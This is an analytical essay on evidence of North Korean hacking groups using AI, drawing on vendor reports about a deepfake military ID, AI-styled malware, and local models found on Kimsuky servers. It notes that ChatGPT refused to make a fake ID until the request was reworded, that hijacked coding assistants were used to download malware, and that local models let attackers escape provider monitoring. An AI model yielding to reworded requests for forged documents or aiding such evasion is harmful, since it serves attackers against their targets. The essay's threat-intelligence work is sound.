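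The largest gap in the records is what happens after the model answers. A company can read a draft phishing email in its records, but the hacker sends the email from somewhere else, perhaps after rewriting it. In the October 2025 case, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in the campaign Trellix described. Google reported in early 2026 that it was starting to see links between Gemini use and real attacks. Its clearest example is a group of unknown origin that searched for particular email accounts and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. Google did not report a similar attack following UNC2970's use of Gemini. The records therefore can't show whether the NIS was right in January 2024 that North Korean hackers had not yet used AI in an attack.

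Some uses of AI never appear in a company's records. Local models run on the user's own computer, and Genians found that Kimsuky had set up tools to run them. Hackers also need no AI account of their own when they use a victim's. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google had found suspected North Korean hackers abusing victims' coding assistants during break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code to download a* (2026) identifies them as UNC1069, the group that had asked Gemini for excuses in Spanish. Google learned of the abuse from the intrusions.

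## What attacks and the hackers' own machines revealed

An AI company can read a user's prompts but rarely learns what the user did with the answers. Security firms that investigate break-ins can examine the email a victim received, the malicious code it installed, and sometimes the logs on a server the attackers controlled, but they usually have to infer whether AI helped make any of it. Their evidence is still better suited than account records to testing the NIS's judgement that North Korean hackers had not yet used AI in an actual attack.

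### The forged military ID

Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025) describes a spear-phishing email that the South Korean security firm detected on 17 July 2025. The email seemed to come from a South Korean military institution and asked the recipient to review a draft identity card for the military's civilian employees. It linked to a compressed file with the recipient's real name in the title. Opening the shortcut inside displayed a picture of an ID card and, in the background, installed malware disguised as an update to Hancom Office, a South Korean office suite. The malware could steal data and let the attackers control the computer remotely.

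Accounts of the target differ. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025) reports an attempted attack on a military-related organisation, but Genians says the hackers impersonated the defence institution and doesn't identify the recipient. Lee (2025), in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID*, lists journalists, researchers and human rights activists among the targets. Genians gives the same list for a related wave of phishing in June. Lee says it was unclear how many victims the hackers had breached.

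Genians linked the picture to ChatGPT because the service's name appeared in the file's metadata, which records how the file was made. A commercial detection tool also rated the picture 98 per cent likely to be a deepfake. The metadata is better evidence because the detector could only suggest that some AI system had made the picture. Metadata can be faked, but a hacker trying to pass off an ID as real has no reason to add ChatGPT's name to it. Genians' researchers also asked ChatGPT to make such an ID. It refused until they reworded the request, so the hackers could have made the picture this way.

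The English edition of the report identifies the attackers only as a "state-sponsored threat group", while the edition reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Deepfake-Based Forgery of South Korean Military Official ID Cards* (2025) names Kimsuky. The attribution rests mainly on reused code. The attackers used the same malware as in the June phishing, and their scripts contained odd labels also found in a February attack that impersonated a research organisation on Korean unification.

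By July 2025, "not yet" was no longer true. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* calls the case one of the first confirmed uses of AI for identity fraud in South Korea. The case doesn't show that the NIS official was wrong eighteen months earlier. AI's part in the attack was small. In the sequence Genians describes, the picture reached the computer only after the victim had opened the malicious file, so it helped keep the victim from getting suspicious but didn't give the hackers access.

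### Signs of AI in malicious code

A program doesn't normally carry a record of the tool that wrote it, so investigators look for signs of AI in its style. In March 2026 Microsoft described malware from a North Korean group it calls Coral Sleet. The code marked success and failure with green tick and red cross emojis and had conversational comments about what each part was doing. Other signs of AI that Microsoft lists are long names that restate the obvious, needless layers of structure, and different names for the same thing. Chatbots often write like this because they are explaining the code to a user, which someone writing malware for their own use has little reason to do.

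Some of these signs are weak on their own, since many human programmers write tidy, well-commented code. Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026), about another group linked to North Korea, says that clean structure and comments aren't enough to show that AI wrote the code. It gives more weight to a comment marking where the user should put their own project identifier. Chatbots write such notes for the person who asked for the code, and the hackers had apparently forgotten to delete this one.

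Similar evidence about Kimsuky comes from Securelist's *Kimsuky targets organizations with PebbleDash-based tools*, in which researchers at the security firm Kaspersky describe HelloDoor, malware they first identified in August 2025. It reached victims through a file disguised as an official form for requests about personal data. Its status messages contained emojis, which the researchers took as a sign of an LLM, but also misspellings and broken grammar, which they thought a person had added before or after using the AI. HelloDoor could do little and was probably at an early stage of development. If the researchers are right, though, Kimsuky was using AI-written malware within weeks of using AI to forge the ID.

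Microsoft found more visible traces of AI in the job fraud. A group it calls Jasper Sleet used a face-swapping app to put North Korean IT workers' faces on stolen identity documents. Some of the fake applicants' CVs used slightly altered versions of the same AI-made portrait. The workers also used voice-changing software in interviews to hide their accents.

In March 2026, Microsoft reported early experiments with agentic AI, meaning systems that plan steps and use tools without a person prompting each one, but no large-scale use. It attributed the lack of wider use largely to unreliability and operational constraints. Coral Sleet had gone furthest, using agentic tools to create fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy malware. In general, people still chose the targets and decided when to attack. By October, Microsoft was reporting that North Korean hackers were expanding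 their use of AI.

Another group combined heavy use of AI with serious theft. Expel's *Inside Lazarus* reports that the group, which the security firm calls HexagonalRodent, took cryptocurrency wallets worth as much as $12 million in three months, mainly by targeting software developers. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* says that Expel's data showed the group using ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. It's hard to say how much the hackers would have stolen without these tools.

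### What Kimsuky kept on its servers

The most detailed evidence comes from a report that Genians published on 10 August 2026. Genians had spent months tracking the servers Kimsuky used to control its malware and analysing their logs. The attacks targeted foreign diplomatic missions and the military, security and cryptocurrency sectors. The hackers also used the servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and study AI. The logs included keystrokes, text copied to the clipboard and the titles of open windows. Spying malware collects this kind of data, so the hackers may have recorded themselves while testing their tools.

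Genians found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three ordinary programs for running local models that anyone can download. Ollama creates a pair of key files the first time it runs, and both were there, so someone had run the program, not just downloaded it. Genians also found installers for GPT4All and Msty, along with the folders or components that appear after installation. It took the three programs together as a sign that the group was comparing ways to run models.

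GPT4All had also created a database, as it does when a user sets up its feature for asking questions about their own documents. The feature uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches documents the user has chosen for passages relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer based on them. A spy with ten thousand stolen emails could ask which ones mention a particular negotiation, without reading them all, training a model on them, or sending them to an AI company.

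Genians warned about this use, and a group like Kimsuky would want to speed up the slow work of sorting through stolen material. But the database only shows that the hackers tried to connect some documents to a model. Those documents may not have been stolen, and could have been programming manuals.

The hackers had also collected components for building AI agents into their own programs and for connecting those programs to OpenAI's commercial services. They had saved Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech-recognition model, along with a Korean tutorial on turning recordings into text. They had saved other web pages explaining machine learning and LLMs to programmers who use C#, the main language of the group's own tools. A skilled AI developer would have had little need for several of these guides.

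Genians found no sign that the group had trained a new model. The logs contained neither the large datasets needed for training nor the files that training produces. Genians judged that the hackers were in the "research and knowledge acquisition stage" and were learning to use existing AI in their attacks. These findings don't support the NIS's 2024 remark about North Korean efforts to develop home-grown AI, although other North Koreans may have been doing so.

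Press coverage blurred this distinction. The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* says the group built "its own local large language model" and RAG environments, which readers could easily take to mean that Kimsuky had created a model, when it had set up software for running other people's models. Genians is partly to blame, because its report also says the group had gone beyond mere experiments. The installers and tutorials fit the more cautious description better.

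### What the hackers asked

The logs also contain some of the hackers' questions, which neither the NIS nor Microsoft had published in 2024. Two closely match the NIS's claims. The hackers asked where to search for people who use Bitcoin, apparently to find targets, and how hackers attack using documents that exploit software flaws, apparently to learn techniques.

| Question in the logs | Closest claim by the NIS | Shown to reach a chatbot? |
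|---|---|---|
| Where to find Bitcoin users | Searching for hacking targets | No |
| How hackers attack with malicious documents | Searching for hacking techniques | No |
| How to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software | Searching for hacking techniques | Yes, ChatGPT |
| Whether some material exposes wallet, email and other personal details | None | No |

Only the antivirus question can be traced to a chatbot. The hacker typed it in Korean and put it through Google Translate. Genians repeated the translation and got exactly the English text recorded on the clipboard. According to the logs, someone then pasted text into a ChatGPT window and pressed Enter. The question is fairly harmless in itself, since an office's IT staff might ask it too.

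The request about personal details reads like an AI prompt, with its call for a thorough analysis, its warning not to be careless, and its closing thanks. The user may have wanted a model to pick out valuable information from a victim's files. Genians found the English translation on the clipboard and said it was possible that someone had pasted it into an AI service, but found no record of this.

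The Bitcoin and document questions come from records of searches and translations. Genians says the user had a habit of translating questions and then entering them into ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that these two were entered there too. They could equally have been entered into an ordinary search engine. So the two questions that best fit the NIS's description are good evidence of what the hackers wanted to know, but not of how they used AI.

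The activity that Genians describes also took place long after the NIS briefing, which further limits the comparison. Logs of a hacker asking ChatGPT about antivirus settings in 2026 make it more believable that colleagues asked similar questions in 2023, when the service was already public, but they don't prove that this happened.

### The AI-made decoys

Kimsuky had long reused stolen documents as decoys, the harmless-looking files that victims see while malware installs itself. According to Genians, the group has repeatedly used documents made with generative AI instead since the start of 2026. The firm bases this conclusion on the files' metadata, similar structure and polished design.

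This evidence is weaker than the metadata in the forged ID. Two English-language decoys from March 2026 list their author as a free programming tool that generates Word documents. Both files have creation times within a minute after 5 a.m., on dates thirteen days apart. That suggests a program made them on a schedule, but businesses have long used such automation to produce invoices and form letters without AI.

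A third decoy had emojis in its headings and the uniform layout typical of AI presentation tools. It also imitated material from a South Korean company that sells AI-powered investment strategies, so its style may have come from that material. Polished formatting is weak evidence of AI use because a template or a careful human can also produce it.

The logs are somewhat better evidence. One of the hackers edited a document about a cryptocurrency platform in Cursor, an AI tool, and then opened a PDF generated from that document. However, Cursor also works as a plain text editor, so the hacker may not have used its AI features.

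### Whose machines they were

This evidence is relevant to the NIS's claim only if the people in the logs were North Korean. The language is the strongest personal clue. The user wrote words such as "history" and "exposed" with an initial *r* sound that North Korean spelling keeps and South Korean spelling drops or changes to *n*. The user kept these spellings through repeated corrections with the backspace key, so Genians took them to be habits rather than typing errors. But many ethnic Koreans in China follow similar conventions, so the spelling doesn't establish the user's nationality.

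The other personal traces are weaker evidence. The computer's manufacturer appeared as "Arirang", a brand of North Korean phones and tablets, but Genians itself says that this label isn't enough to establish where the machine came from. The user had a Chinese-language version of WPS Office, which is consistent with either a North Korean working in China or a Chinese hacker. The machine also ran Astrill, a commercial service for hiding a user's location that North Korean IT workers often use but anyone can buy.

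Genians also based its attribution on technical similarities. The attackers disguised files with the same method used in an early 2024 campaign that Genians had already attributed to Kimsuky, and the operation resembled another from 2023. These similarities support the attribution only to the extent that the earlier attributions were right, and hackers can copy each other's methods.

A leak in August 2025 shows that this kind of evidence can mislead. Two hackers obtained data from the workstation of someone attacking South Korea and Taiwan, and wrote in the hacking magazine Phrack that they believed the person belonged to Kimsuky. But The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government But Was It Really North Korea* (2025) reports a broad consensus that the operations were run from China, noting that the operator kept translating Korean into Chinese and scheduled work around Chinese holidays.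 Intel 471's *The Phrack Leak* concludes that the operator seemed to be a native Chinese speaker with only basic Korean. *Larva-25010*, from the South Korean security firm AhnLab, reports the Kimsuky claim but uses a neutral name for the hacker.

The user in Genians' logs composed questions in Korean and translated them into English, so a Korean speaker is much more likely here than in the Phrack case. Together with the spelling and the links to earlier attacks, this makes Kimsuky the most plausible candidate, though not a certain one.

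Genians also benefits commercially if AI-assisted attacks seem hard to spot by eye. Its August report argues that defenders can no longer rely on spotting clumsy documents and should instead watch for suspicious behaviour on computers, then presents the company's own product for doing so. Its press release on the ChatGPT case, which involved a forged ID, also promotes the company's experience and technology. Genians published technical details that let other firms look for the same malware, but outsiders can't use them to check what the hackers typed. A Reuters story on the August report said that the company's findings "could not be independently verified".

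### What local models hide

When a hacker uses ChatGPT, OpenAI can read the prompts, refuse to answer, and close the account, as it did with suspected North Korean users in 2024 and 2025. It can't do any of this when the hacker runs a model locally, and the model's developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Working locally also removes the risk that an American company will see what a spy agency has stolen.

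The hackers may have kept using ChatGPT alongside local models because large models need expensive hardware, and those that fit on an ordinary computer are usually less capable than the leading commercial services. AI companies can therefore still see some of a group's activity, but perhaps only the least revealing part. If OpenAI had looked at the antivirus question, it would have found one short English sentence about a Windows setting. The Korean original, with any clue to the writer's background, stayed in the hackers' own logs.

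When hackers run an AI model locally, investigators have to find traces of its use on the hackers' equipment or on a server the hackers left exposed. Genians could study Kimsuky's use of AI because the group kept its experiments on the same servers it used for its attacks, which a more careful group would avoid.
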